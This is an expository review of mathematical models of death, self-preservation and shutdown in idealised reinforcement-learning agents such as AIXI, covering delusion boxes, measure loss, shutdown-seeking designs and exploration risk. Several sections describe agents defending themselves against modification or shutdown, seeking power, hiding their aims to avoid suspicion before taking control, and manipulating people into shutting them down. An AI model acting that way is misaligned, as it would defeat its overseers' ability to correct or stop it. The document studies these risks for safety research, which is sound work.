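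The proof also depends on two assumptions that Ring and Orseau do not list. One is that nobody can take the box away. If people could disconnect it, the reinforcement-learning agent would have a reason to defend it, even at some risk to its code. An agent that earned 1 per step with the box and 0.4 without it would accept up to a 60% risk of becoming the zero-reward simpleton to keep the box. The survival agent would give up the box to avoid any such risk.

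The other is that the environment treats the two agents' programs alike. The environment can read the programs, which differ because they contain different utility functions. An overseer who replaced only reward-maximisers would endanger only one of the two agents.

The result covers only informed agents, and Ring and Orseau only conjecture that it extends to learning agents. A reinforcement-learning agent that has not yet found the box still takes risks for reward, as in the example with the payout of 1, and it may lose its code before it finds the box. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) noted that little research had addressed agents that modify themselves through actions whose consequences they do not yet know.

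### Goal-seekers and prediction-seekers

A goal-seeking agent usually cannot watch for danger while it uses the delusion box, because false observations replace the real ones. Ring and Orseau expect that the agent may first look for a safe state, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box for as long as it needs. Otherwise, they expect it to pursue its goal in the inner environment without the box, unless that is dangerous enough to make the box more attractive.

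The agent's discounting limits how much safety it will seek. Its weights halve with every step, so taking $k$ steps to find a hiding place divides the value of the goal by $2^k$. If hiding takes three steps and then guarantees safety, it is worthwhile only if the agent would otherwise have less than a 1/8 chance of completing the false observations.

A goal-seeking agent has no further reason to survive once it has received its single payout. Ring and Orseau nevertheless conclude that all three agents that use the box become "mere survival agents", which can be true of the goal-seeker only until it reaches its goal.

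The argument for the prediction-seeking agent uses a different simpleton, which sets the box to pass on the inner environment's real output. If the environment is complex, an agent that turns into this simpleton will make many prediction errors for a long time. An agent that keeps its code can set the box to show a predictable sequence and make no prediction errors. The informed prediction-seeker therefore behaves much like a survival agent.

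A learning prediction-seeker needs information about the environment to stay safe, but observations that bring new information also lead to prediction errors. Suppose it cares about its next 100 predictions and would get half of them wrong if it saw the real world. Looking at the real world ten times would mean about 5 fewer correct predictions. If it never looked and lost its code halfway through, it would make about 25 fewer. If looking always revealed the threat in time, it would be worthwhile when the probability of the threat was above 0.2.

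The dilemma is less severe than Ring and Orseau suggest, because the agent can program the box as an alarm. The box could show a blank screen unless the real observation contained a sign of danger. The agent would always predict a blank screen, and would be wrong only when the alarm went off. But to write this program, it would first have to learn which observations signal danger.

### Knowledge is worth some risk

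The knowledge-seeking agent also has to protect its code, because a simpleton would not choose informative actions. But Ring and Orseau argue that it is not a survival agent. They make the argument for a simpler relative, a surprise-seeking agent, whose utility is 1 whenever its observation differs from its prediction. If a modified agent observes only a predictable 0, then the agent can be surprised only while its code is intact. The reverse does not hold, because an agent with intact code may see nothing surprising. (Their text attaches these two explanations to the wrong directions of the implication, but the conclusion is unaffected.)

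The survival agent and the surprise-seeker behave differently in some environments, which does not follow merely from their having different utility functions. Suppose an agent knows everything about a sealed room in which its code is safe. Outside there is much to learn, but also a 10% chance at every step of losing its code permanently. The survival agent stays in the room. The surprise-seeker leaves because nothing in the room can surprise it. It would go somewhere safer if it could learn as much there, which is why Ring and Orseau describe the knowledge-seeker as more timid when it can die.

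### Do reward-maximisers in general become survival machines?

Ring and Orseau believe that, beyond their special case, real-world reinforcement-learning agents could behave precisely like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues similarly that a future AI able to set its own reward would still need electricity and spare parts, and that its operators might interfere if they noticed. It would therefore try to preserve itself and gain control of its surroundings, perhaps including much of human society. Before taking control, it might pursue ordinary rewards only to avoid suspicion.

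The 2011 model supports only part of this argument. An agent that already receives the maximum reward has nothing left to gain, so it will act only to avoid losing that reward. How much it does depends on the threats it faces and what it can do about them. The model does not include an electricity supply or spare parts, and it does not show that seizing control would be safer than hiding.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, reached a related conclusion without a delusion box. They studied which actions are optimal for most reward functions in Markov decision processes, where, unlike in Hutter's theory, the agent can return to earlier states. Suppose an agent cares about its average reward over an infinite future, and can either shut down or reach any of nine other states and stay there forever. If the rewards of the ten states are drawn independently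 from the same continuous distribution, shutting down has only a one in ten chance of being best. They proved a general version of this result for environments with certain symmetries, which often occur where an agent can be shut down or destroyed.

This theorem covers many more reward functions than Ring and Orseau's result, but its conclusion is weaker. An agent that keeps its options open is not a survival agent, because it will shut down if its reward function favours that. The theorem also counts reward functions regardless of whether designers would choose them. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) acknowledges that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and extends the results to cases where only some reward functions are plausible.

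*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about how an agent's preferences affect its behavior toward a shutdown button. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about outcomes and is indifferent to whether it has tampered with the button. Under these assumptions, the agent will prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers to stay on, and will press the button itself if it prefers to be off. In Ring and Orseau's model, the simpleton's reward of 0 determines this preference in advance.

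Thorstad objects to using such results as evidence that dangerous AI systems would be hard to shut down. An agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want. A shutdown request is also evidence that continuing could have very bad consequences, which may lead the agent to prefer shutting down. Neither objection has much force against a reward-maximiser with a working delusion box. Its reward will be 1 whatever happens to anyone else, so it would treat the request only as a warning that someone may be about to change its code. The objections are much stronger against extending the result to agents that care about the world outside the box.

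## Death as missing probability

In Ring and Orseau's model, an agent that loses its code still receives observations. In 2016, Martin and colleagues proposed a more final kind of death, after which the agent receives no observations. Describing it requires no addition to AIXI, because they treat the measure loss already in the universal prior as the probability of death.

For an environment $\nu$, after history $h$ and action $a$, the measure loss is

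$$L_\nu(ha) = 1 - \sum_o \nu(o \mid ha)$$

Suppose $\nu$ gives a bright screen probability 0.5 and a dark screen probability 0.3, and no other observation is possible. The measure loss is then 0.2, so the agent has a 20% chance of dying at this step. Interpreting the missing probability as death fits the formalism well, because without a new observation the policy has no input and the interaction stops. The definition can also represent any chance of death for each action after each history, since some semimeasure has exactly those losses.

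### A death state that pays nothing

Another way to model death is as a trap, a state that the agent cannot leave. Once there, the agent receives the same "death observation" at every step, whatever it does. The reward in this observation matters because the agent expects to collect it forever.

Martin and colleagues prove that the two definitions are equivalent for an agent that maximises value, provided the death state pays 0. Starting from any semimeasure $\mu$, they construct an environment $\mu'$ with a death state:

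- Until the agent dies, $\mu'$ gives every ordinary observation the same probability as $\mu$ does.
- It gives the missing probability, $L_\mu(ha)$, to the death observation, which carries a reward of 0.
- Once the death observation has appeared, it appears at every later step with probability 1.

The probabilities in $\mu'$ sum to 1, so nothing is missing. Now let $w_k$ be the weight of the reward at step $k$, and let $\mu^\pi(h)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ and environment $\mu$ together produce the history $h$. The value of the policy is

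$$v^\pi_\mu = \sum_k w_k \sum_{h:\,|h|=k} \mu^\pi(h)\; r_k$$

where $r_k$ is the last reward in $h$. In $\mu'$, some histories of length $k$ contain the death observation and some do not. Those without it have the same probabilities and rewards as in $\mu$, so they contribute the same amount. Those with it end in a reward of 0, so they contribute nothing. Every policy therefore has the same value in both environments, and the agent makes the same choices.

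Building a reward-maximiser on a semimeasure implicitly sets the reward for being dead to 0, although the agent's definition never states that value. Martin and colleagues add that an agent can therefore reason effectively about death without representing it explicitly or in a form its designers could read.

The result depends on how the agent adds up its rewards. Hutter's original formula for AIXI with an infinite horizon takes the total reward of each history up to step $m$, weights it by the probability of reaching step $m$, and lets $m$ grow without limit. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that this formula ignores every reward the agent collects in a life that ends. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while the other gives 0.01 once and then 0 forever. An agent that uses the original formula chooses the 0.01, because the history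 with the reward of 1 never reaches the later steps and so gets no weight. Martin and colleagues, like Ring and Orseau, use the recursive version, which counts each reward as it arrives.

### Why the zero point matters

Martin and colleagues then prove two theorems about AIμ, the informed reward-maximiser. If rewards are never negative, AIμ will not take an action that is certain to end the interaction immediately. Such an action is worth 0. The theorem assumes that some available action has a value other than 0, and with non-negative rewards this value must be positive, so the agent prefers that action. (Without the assumption, an agent that expected a reward of 0 forever would have no preference between living and dying.)

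If all rewards are strictly negative, AIμ instead takes an action that is certain to kill it, because every action that might let it survive is worth less than 0, the value of death. Martin and colleagues sometimes state this result for rewards between −1 and 0, but an agent that could collect exactly 0 forever would be indifferent between that and dying.

This is odd because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, normally makes no difference to a reward-maximiser with an infinite horizon. Here, multiplying still makes no difference, but adding a constant can change the agent's behaviour because it shifts every reward except the implicit 0 for death.

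A designer could easily overlook this, as the knowledge-seeking agent of 2011 shows. Its utility is $-\rho(h)$, which is below 0 for every history it can live through. If some action were certain to end its interaction, the agent would take it, even though it would then learn nothing more. Adding 1 to the utility would make the agent avoid that action, and would not change its choices when nothing can end the interaction.

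Certain death is an extreme case. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment in which death is only likely. Action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 1/2 chance that the interaction ends before the payment arrives. The reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$, so the weights add up to 1. The two simplest policies are worth

$$\text{always action 1:}\quad \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}\cdot 1 = 1$$

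$$\text{always action 2:}\quad \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2 = \frac{2}{3}$$

The extra factor of $2^{-t}$ is the chance that the agent is still there to receive payment number $t$. The agent chooses action 1.

Subtracting 3 from every reward changes the reward for action 1 to −2 and for action 2 to −1. The value of always taking action 1 is then −2, and the value of always taking action 2 is $-1 \cdot \frac{1}{3} = -\frac{1}{3}$, so the agent now chooses action 2.

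If nothing could end the interaction, the subtraction would not change the agent's choice. Both policies would collect every reward, so both would lose 3. Their values would fall from 1 and 2 to −2 and −1, and the agent would still choose action 2. In the perilous environment, an agent that always takes action 1 also loses 3, but one that always takes action 2 loses only 1, because on average it receives a third of the weighted rewards.

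The preference reverses well before the rewards become negative, as soon as more than 0.5 is subtracted from each. Subtracting 0.6, for instance, leaves rewards of 0.4 and 1.4, and the policies are then worth 0.40 and about 0.47. The agent now accepts a 50% risk of death at every step, even though its rewards are all positive. Martin and colleagues' abstract calls agents at the cautious end of the scale "dogmatically self-preserving", which is too strong. Positive rewards keep an agent from choosing certain death, but whether it accepts a smaller risk depends on the size of the bonus. With the original rewards of 1 and 2, the agent in this example would choose action 2 if the risk were below 1/3 per step.

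### Giving an early end its own utility

The reversal does not violate expected utility theory. Hay (2007), in *Universal Semimeasures*, proved that every semimeasure corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability measure $P$ over finite and infinite sequences. The probability missing after a history $h$ is then the probability that the history ends at $h$.

Wyeth and Hutter prove a version of this theorem for histories and use it to extend AIXI beyond rewards. Their utility function $u$ assigns a number to every complete history, finite or infinite, and the agent maximises the ordinary expected value of $u$ under $P$. The designer therefore has to choose a utility for each history that ends early.

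Adding a constant to the utility of every complete history changes no preference, because $P$ sums to 1. But subtracting 3 from every *reward* changes the agent's goal, because it makes short histories relatively more attractive. In the perilous environment, it lowers the utility of an infinite history by 3 and that of a history that ends after one payment by 1.5, but doesn't change the utility of a history that ends before any payment.

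A designer who wants to shift the rewards without this side effect can add an explicit death state and shift its reward too. If the reward for being dead is −3 per step, always taking action 2 has value $-\frac{1}{3} - 3\cdot\frac{2}{3} = -\frac{7}{3}$. That is less than −2, so the agent returns to action 1.

Some utility functions leave the agent with no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter require $u$ to be continuous, which means roughly that events far enough in the future can change it only slightly. In their example of a utility function that is not continuous, an agent receives a single undiscounted reward of $1 - 1/t$, where $t$ is the first step at which it takes action 1. Acting at step 10 earns 0.9 and acting at step 100 earns 0.99, so waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

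### An agent built to end itself

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safety device. Other researchers had proposed tripwires, which shut a system down if it violates a stated condition, but a sufficiently intelligent system might find a way around the condition. An agent with negative rewards would need no such condition, because it would try to end itself once it was competent enough to find a way, instead of continuing to improve itself.

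They also warn that a self-destructive agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge. Their theorems describe incomputable agents, so the agents people actually build may behave differently.

The theorem covers only an agent that can end its interaction with certainty at the next step, which is less than the proposal needs. If death is further away, the agent weighs the negative rewards of reaching it against those of staying alive. Suppose it receives −0.1 per step where it is, and could reach a certain death by first enduring one step at −1. With weights of $2^{-t}$, staying is worth −0.1 and leaving is worth −0.5, so it stays. With weights of $0.99^t$, staying is worth −9.9 and leaving is worth −0.99, so it leaves. The theorem does not limit what a patient agent might do to other people while trying to reach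 its death.

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, developed the idea into a proposal for AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. The designers put an obstacle between the system and its off switch, such as a safe that opens only to someone who can crack cryptographic codes, and offer access to the switch in exchange for useful work. A system that cannot hack has to do the work, but if it learns to hack, it will open the safe and switch itself off. Goldstein and Robinson worry that a system trained to press a button might come to care about the button itself and stop it from causing shutdown. They cite Martin and colleagues' negative rewards as a possible way to build in the goal more deeply.

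The standard objection is that such a system would manipulate people into shutting it down, perhaps by being as annoying or frightening as possible. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this is a safe way to fail, because the designers can switch the system off and try again with a better environment. They might, for example, respond to misbehaviour with a slow shutdown that leaves the system too little computing power to do much. The reply is convincing if the system only produces disturbing pictures, but less so if its first attempt to frighten people does serious damage. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, sets out assumptions under which a similar scheme would work, including that people stop building stronger systems after one shuts itself down, and calls these assumptions rather strong.

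### When a hypothesis stops predicting

All of this assumes that missing probability means the interaction might end. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that AIXI's measure loss tends to coincide with a chance of death.

The missing probability comes from programs that stop producing output. One can read each program literally, as a description of a world that may end, or treat the mixture as a practical way to combine many predictors, none of which has to be true. On the second view, a program that stops producing output makes no further predictions, which is a defect of the hypothesis and carries no information about what will happen to the agent.

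Wyeth develops the objection in an essay, *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*. Programs tend to stop producing output after histories that are simple to describe. For example, a short program can produce output for exactly one million steps and then stop, because "one million" takes few bits to specify. Nothing has to happen to the agent's hardware at that step. Some of the histories after which probability goes missing may involve the agent's destruction, but many will not.

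Conversely, AIXI could expect its hardware to be destroyed without expecting its observations to end, because its hypotheses describe only a stream of observations. Wyeth imagines two ways the stream might continue. The screen might go black, or it might keep showing the room as before while AIXI's actions no longer had any effect. People often picture the time after their own death in one of these ways when they plan for it. An AIXI that expected either might plan sensibly around its destruction without any measure loss. If it expected a black screen, the value it placed on being destroyed would depend on the rewards it expected to see there, which could be anything.

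### The worst case as an expectation

If missing probability means that the agent has no prediction, it needs another way to calculate an expected utility. Wyeth and Hutter take one from imprecise probability theory, which describes the beliefs of someone who knows too little to settle on a single distribution. Such a person's beliefs form a credal set, a set of distributions that are all compatible with what the person knows. The credal set of a semimeasure $\nu$ contains every probability measure $p$ such that

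$$p(A) \geq \nu(A) \quad \text{for every event } A$$

For example, suppose $\nu$ gives probability 1/4 to a first bit of 0 and 1/4 to a first bit of 1, with the other half missing. The compatible distributions can give a first bit of 0 any probability from 1/4 to 3/4.

A cautious agent could evaluate each option using the compatible distribution that gives that option the lowest expected payoff. For example, suppose a bet pays 2 if the bit is 0 and 1 if the bit is 1. In the worst case, 0 has probability 1/4 and 1 has probability 3/4, so the bet is worth $\frac{1}{4}\cdot 2 + \frac{3}{4}\cdot 1 = 1.25$. If the missing 1/2 were instead the probability of death, with a payoff of 0, the bet would be worth only $\frac{1}{4}\cdot 2 + \frac{1}{4}\cdot 1 = 0.75$.

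The Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet, gives this worst-case expectation directly. For a utility function $u$ that is never negative, it is

$$\int_0^\infty \nu(u \geq b)\; db \;=\; \min_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_p[u]$$

where $p$ ranges over the compatible distributions. The left side adds up the payoff in layers. The bet pays at least 1 whatever happens, which contributes 1. It pays a further 1 only if the bit is 0, which contributes 1/4.

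For a history-based agent, the integral assigns the probability missing after a history to the worst infinite continuation of that history. If rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, the worst continuation has reward 0 at every step. The agent's total is then the reward it had received before the predictions stopped, the same as when missing probability is interpreted as death. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two value functions agree in this case.

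In the perilous environment they do not agree, because the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, and the worst continuation pays 1 forever. If the agent always takes action 2, the predictions stop after exactly $k$ payments with probability $2^{-(k+1)}$. Those payments are worth $2(1-2^{-k})$, and a reward of 1 at every later step adds $2^{-k}$, for a total of $2 - 2^{-k}$. Wyeth and Hutter note that the value is higher than 2/3 here, and their definitions make it

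$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} 2^{-(k+1)}\,\big(2 - 2^{-k}\big) = 2 - \frac{2}{3} = \frac{4}{3}$$

Always taking action 1 is still worth 1, so an agent that uses the worst-case rule takes action 2, while an agent that treats the missing half of the probability as death does not.

The table compares these rules, along with rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. The first value in each pair is for always taking action 1, and the second is for always taking action 2.

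| Treatment of the missing half | Rewards 1 and 2 | Choice | All rewards lowered by 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 and 2/3 | 1 | −2 and −1/3 | 2 |
| Worst case, only these rewards possible | 1 and 4/3 | 2 | −2 and −5/3 | 2 |
| Worst case, a reward of 0 also possible before the shift | 1 and 2/3 | 1 | −2 and −7/3 | 1 |
| Rescaling | 1 and 2 | 2 | −2 and −1 | 2 |

Only the agent that expects to die changes its choice when the rewards shift. Under the worst-case rule, the lowest possible reward shifts along with the others, so every policy loses exactly 3. But this rule has its own drawback, because the agent's choice depends on the list of possible rewards. Adding 0 to the list switches the agent from action 2 to action 1, even though this environment never gives a reward of 0.

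### What can be approximated from below

The worst-case rule has a technical advantage. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if a program can approximate a non-negative utility function from below, a program can also approximate the worst-case value from below. The universal mixture can be approximated from below too.

The estimate never falls as the computation continues. If a slow program has printed nothing since history $h$, its weight counts as missing after $h$ for now, and the rule values that weight at the worst possible continuation. If the program later prints another observation, its weight moves to a particular continuation, which is at least as good.

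If missing probability is read as death, a program can approximate the value from below only for some utility functions. If rewards can be negative, a history that seemed to have ended may turn out to continue with a loss, which lowers the estimate. If no reward is positive, the estimates can only fall, so a program can approximate the value from above but generally not from below. If rewards can have either sign, the estimates can move both ways. The general death reading also allows preferences that no worst-case rule can represent, such as preferring an early end to the worst possible life.

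Similarly, Leike and Hutter preferred the recursive value function because it makes near-optimal behaviour easier to compute. They declined to debate whether environments really can end. With non-negative rewards and an infinite horizon, some limit computable policy always stays within a fixed margin of the best value. This means a program can keep revising its guess about what the policy does, and the guess eventually stops changing, although nobody can tell when it has. With the original formula, there are universal machines and margins for which no such policy exists.

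Wyeth and Hutter say that their reading does not by itself justify pessimism, and ease of approximation does not justify it either. In the essay, Wyeth is more confident that the missing probability represents ignorance than that an ignorant agent should be pessimistic, and finds some support for rescaling. The rescaled universal prior can learn a pattern in part of a sequence even if the rest is unpredictable, as when every second bit copies the one before it. The version with missing probability can fail to learn such patterns.

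Wyeth also mentions a possible technical argument for pessimism. A short program can imitate the true environment until some simple history occurs and then print the worst possible observations forever. The universal prior gives such a program considerable weight, so AIXI already gives weight to the worst case. However, a similar argument can apply to a program that prints the best possible observations, which suggests a rule that gives weight to both extremes. A reader of Wyeth's essay defended a milder pessimism, arguing that AIXI cannot steer events it cannot predict, so those events will turn out about average, which is much worse than the results AIXI gets when it can plan. This argument supports expecting an ordinary outcome where AIXI cannot predict, and in the perilous environment that expectation would make action 2 look even better than the worst-case rule does.

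## What a surviving agent learns about its risk of death

If missing probability means death, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at each step is the measure loss $L_\xi(ha)$ of the universal mixture. Martin and colleagues also asked how this estimate changes with experience. They call an environment safe if its measure loss is zero after every history, and risky otherwise.

In a safe, computable environment, the agent's estimated risk of death, which is the amount by which its probabilities sum to less than 1, goes to zero with probability 1. This happens because the predictions of $\xi$ converge to those of the true environment $\mu$ for the actions the agent takes. The true probabilities add up to 1, so the sum of the agent's probabilities approaches 1.

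In a risky environment the estimate also goes to zero, whatever the true risk is.

### Survival as evidence

Every risky environment $\mu$ has a safe counterpart, $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, which rescales the probabilities of the possible observations at each step so that they add up to 1. If $\mu$ gives a bright screen probability 0.54, a dark screen 0.36 and death 0.10, then $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ gives the two screens 0.6 and 0.4. Each screen is 0.9 times as likely under $\mu$ as under $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, so surviving such a step multiplies the agent's odds on $\mu$ against $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ by 0.9.

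Suppose the agent considers only these two environments and starts with equal belief in each. After $t$ steps the odds for the risky one are $0.9^t$.

| Steps survived | Chance of surviving this long if the world is risky | Belief that the world is risky | Estimated chance of dying at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 2.6% |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 1.1% |
| 44 | 0.0097 | 0.0096 | 0.1% |

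After 44 steps the odds are about 1 to 100, although the true risk may still be 10%. Martin and colleagues prove that these odds never rise, whatever the agent's history. Only the agent's own death would count in favour of $\mu$, and the agent can't update after it dies. Watching other agents die doesn't raise the odds either, because $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ predicts those deaths as well as $\mu$ does.

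This can make a learning agent act differently from an informed one. In the perilous environment of the previous section, the informed agent chooses action 1, worth 1, over action 2, which carries a 1/2 chance of death each time and is worth 2/3. In the safe counterpart, action 2 is worth 2. An agent that gives equal belief to both environments values always taking action 2 at $\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot 2 = \frac{4}{3}$, so it takes the risk. If it survives, it doubles its odds that the environment is safe and takes action 2 again.

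The result holds only if $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ is among the agent's hypotheses. The universal prior includes it whenever $\mu$ is computable. An agent whose hypotheses all included a risk of death of at least 10% per step would never conclude that it was safe.

### What "with probability 1" means for a mortal agent

Martin and colleagues state that the estimate goes to zero with $\mu$-probability 1, which is hard to interpret when the probabilities $\mu$ assigns sum to less than 1. The theorem is about a limit, so it concerns infinite histories. If the risk of death is a constant 10% per step, the agent is certain to die eventually, so infinite histories have a total probability of zero.

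Wyeth and Hutter's extension theorem gives the phrase a literal meaning by turning a semimeasure into an ordinary probability measure over finite and infinite histories. The infinite histories on which the estimate fails to go to zero have total probability 0. This is trivially true if the risk is constant, but more informative if the risk declines. If the risk at step $t$ is $1/(t+1)^2$, for example, the agent has a 1/2 chance of living forever, but the true risk also goes to zero, so the agent is right in the limit. More generally, except on a set of histories with probability 0, an agent that lives forever has faced risks that add up to a finite total, so its true risk must go to zero.

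The proof supports a stronger claim. It bounds the total expected squared difference between the predictions of $\xi$ and $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, and the bound still holds if $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ generates the history. So in a world that behaved like $\mu$ except that the agent never died, the agent's estimate of its risk of death would go to zero with probability 1, even if $\mu$ gave it a 10% risk at every step. This describes what an agent would come to believe if it kept surviving, but it doesn't make survival more likely. In the table's risky world, fewer than one agent in 100 would reach step 44.

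### The cliff

The agent's confidence also extends only to the actions it takes. In an example from Martin and colleagues, one action is always safe and the other, jumping off a cliff, is always fatal. If the agent never jumps, its history is equally probable in the true environment and in a safe one that differs only in what follows a jump, so the odds between the two never change. The agent becomes sure that it will go on living, but it still believes that it could die if it acted differently. It could become sure that it is immortal only if it took risks and survived them.

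(When death is certain, rescaling would mean dividing by zero, so $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ is not defined after a jump. The example works with any safe environment that agrees with $\mu$ about the other action.)

Whether AIXI jumps off the cliff depends on its prior, although Martin and colleagues say that it never will. Their conclusion holds for an agent that knows about the cliff. But if staying put gives a reward of 0.4 at every step, and AIXI assigns probability 0.5 to the hypothesis that jumping leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever, then jumping has an expected reward of 0.5 per step and AIXI jumps.

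### Whether the survivor is making a mistake

Martin and colleagues attribute the result to an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because some outcomes leave nobody to observe them. Researchers who study human extinction disagree about whether such effects should change anyone's beliefs.

In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue that people systematically underestimate how often catastrophes that destroy observers occur, because they rely on observed frequencies. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom had similarly argued that life's survival on Earth for almost 4 billion years doesn't rule out disasters that typically sterilise a planet's neighbourhood every 1,000 years, since any observers would be on a planet that had escaped by luck. By this reasoning, AIXI should not treat its survival as evidence that its risk of death is low, because it could not have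 observed anything else.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not in itself on whether they could easily have had different evidence. Suppose a woman fishes with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches. This normally gives her no evidence about smaller fish. But if she knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that there are no small ones, even though she could not have caught a small fish in either case.

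Thomas's argument also applies to AIXI. Being alive at step 44 is strong evidence that the agent is in the safe world, because survival to that step is certain there and has a probability of about 0.01 in the risky world. Once the agent knows it is alive at step 44, it learns nothing more from having survived step 20. Similarly, a prisoner who survives a firing squad can reasonably suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. *Firing squads and fine-tuning* (2005) defends such inferences against the philosopher Elliott Sober, and traces the opposing view to confusion about which facts to treat as background when comparing hypotheses.

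Counting agents supports Thomas. If 1,000 agents start in the risky world and 1,000 in the safe one, about 10 of the first group and all of the second are alive after 44 steps. A survivor that gives the risky world a probability of about 0.01 therefore matches the proportion of survivors that are in it.

An agent that really starts out uncertain between a safe world and a risky one is right to treat its survival as evidence for the safe one. Martin and colleagues' theorem looks paradoxical because it assumes the risky world is the true one and considers only the survivors, who are by then a tiny, misled minority. No future observation can correct their mistake, whereas someone misled by an early run of heads will correct theirs after seeing more tosses. An outside observer could learn the truth by seeing the agent die, but the agent cannot learn it by surviving. A designer who already knows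 about a danger should therefore build it into the agent's prior.

### Agents that try everything

AIXI may never find out whether a jump would be fatal. Other agents explore enough to learn everything that affects their reward. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that, under an assumption about the true environment, such agents are destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

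A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment $\nu$,

$$\max_{\pi'} v_\nu^{\pi'}(h) - v_\nu^{\pi}(h) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

as the history $h$ grows. Values here are weighted averages of future rewards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weak version requires only that the average shortfall over time goes to zero. Both compare the agent with the best it could do from where it now is, so an agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal if nothing it could do would help.

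In this model the environment always returns another observation, so destruction has to appear in the history. Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave its definition open. It could mean that all later rewards are 0, that observations no longer depend on the agent's actions, or that a particular person who read the history would be convinced the agent had been destroyed.

An agent is incapacitated if it can no longer bring about its own destruction. More precisely, destruction is accessible as long as some recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring in which a fixed, computable plan of $k$ steps would destroy the agent with probability above some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, and inaccessible otherwise. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacity because a person or an autopilot could lose the power to destroy itself only by losing a lot of other power too, though they grant that the word doesn't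 suit a chess program.

The theorem also relies on the No Heaven assumption, under which the value of the agent's situation in the true environment never approaches 1. The agent may receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but it never reaches a point from which near-maximal rewards continue for nearly all of the future it cares about. Under this assumption, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will be either destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. The conclusion is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, because chances of destruction may keep occurring as long as they do not occur at a regular frequency.

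The proof first shows that the agent must follow every computable plan infinitely often in any situation that keeps recurring. Suppose it follows some plan only five times in such a situation. Consider a second environment that is identical to the true one until the sixth attempt, after which every reward is 1. A program can compute this environment, and the agent's history is the same in both. In the second environment, the agent could always have a value of 1 by trying the plan once more, but it never does, and the No Heaven assumption keeps its actual value from approaching 1. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the assumption that it is. The same argument works for any finite number of attempts.

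If each attempt at a plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is at most $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is zero.

As a child, one of the three authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, but it bothered him that he might be missing a huge opportunity. An asymptotically optimal agent has to keep testing such ideas, no matter how many times they have failed.

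The proof covers any event, including good ones, and shows that the agent either causes the event or loses access to it. The theorem gives no timescale, and an agent that permanently locked itself away from every danger would satisfy it, because that agent would count as incapacitated. Cohen and colleagues use the theorem to argue against asymptotic optimality as a design goal, which is the best way to read it. The theorem applies to every strongly or weakly asymptotically optimal agent, including BayesExp, the algorithm that alternates between seeking reward and seeking information.

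The result does not apply to AIXI, which is not asymptotically optimal. Like Ring and Orseau's survival agent, AIXI may stop exploring for good. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives reward 1/2, and the other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to that step never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, testing the second action at the start and returning to the first if the test fails is worth 0.59, against 0.50 for never testing. But once a test at step 100 has failed, the agent assigns probability 102/103 to the step never coming. Another test is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops testing for good. Cohen and colleagues find this reasonable, given the danger to agents that never stop exploring.

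### Learning from a mentor

An agent that must not explore freely needs another source of information. Cohen and colleagues designed Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human or an existing program that the designer trusts. At each step, Mentee either takes the action with the highest expected reward or lets the mentor choose. The probability that it defers depends on how much it expects to learn about the environment and the mentor's policy from watching the mentor for various lengths of time.

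The probability that Mentee defers to the mentor provably goes to zero, and Mentee's value eventually at least matches the mentor's. Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it cannot keep expecting to learn much from the mentor forever. Once that expectation has vanished, Mentee can accurately predict what following the mentor would bring, and it would notice if its own policy did worse.

The experiment placed Mentee in a 10 × 10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps that gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward on average than the mentor and than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The theorems guarantee only that Mentee explores safely, but it could still destroy itself while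 pursuing reward if it generalised badly to a new situation.

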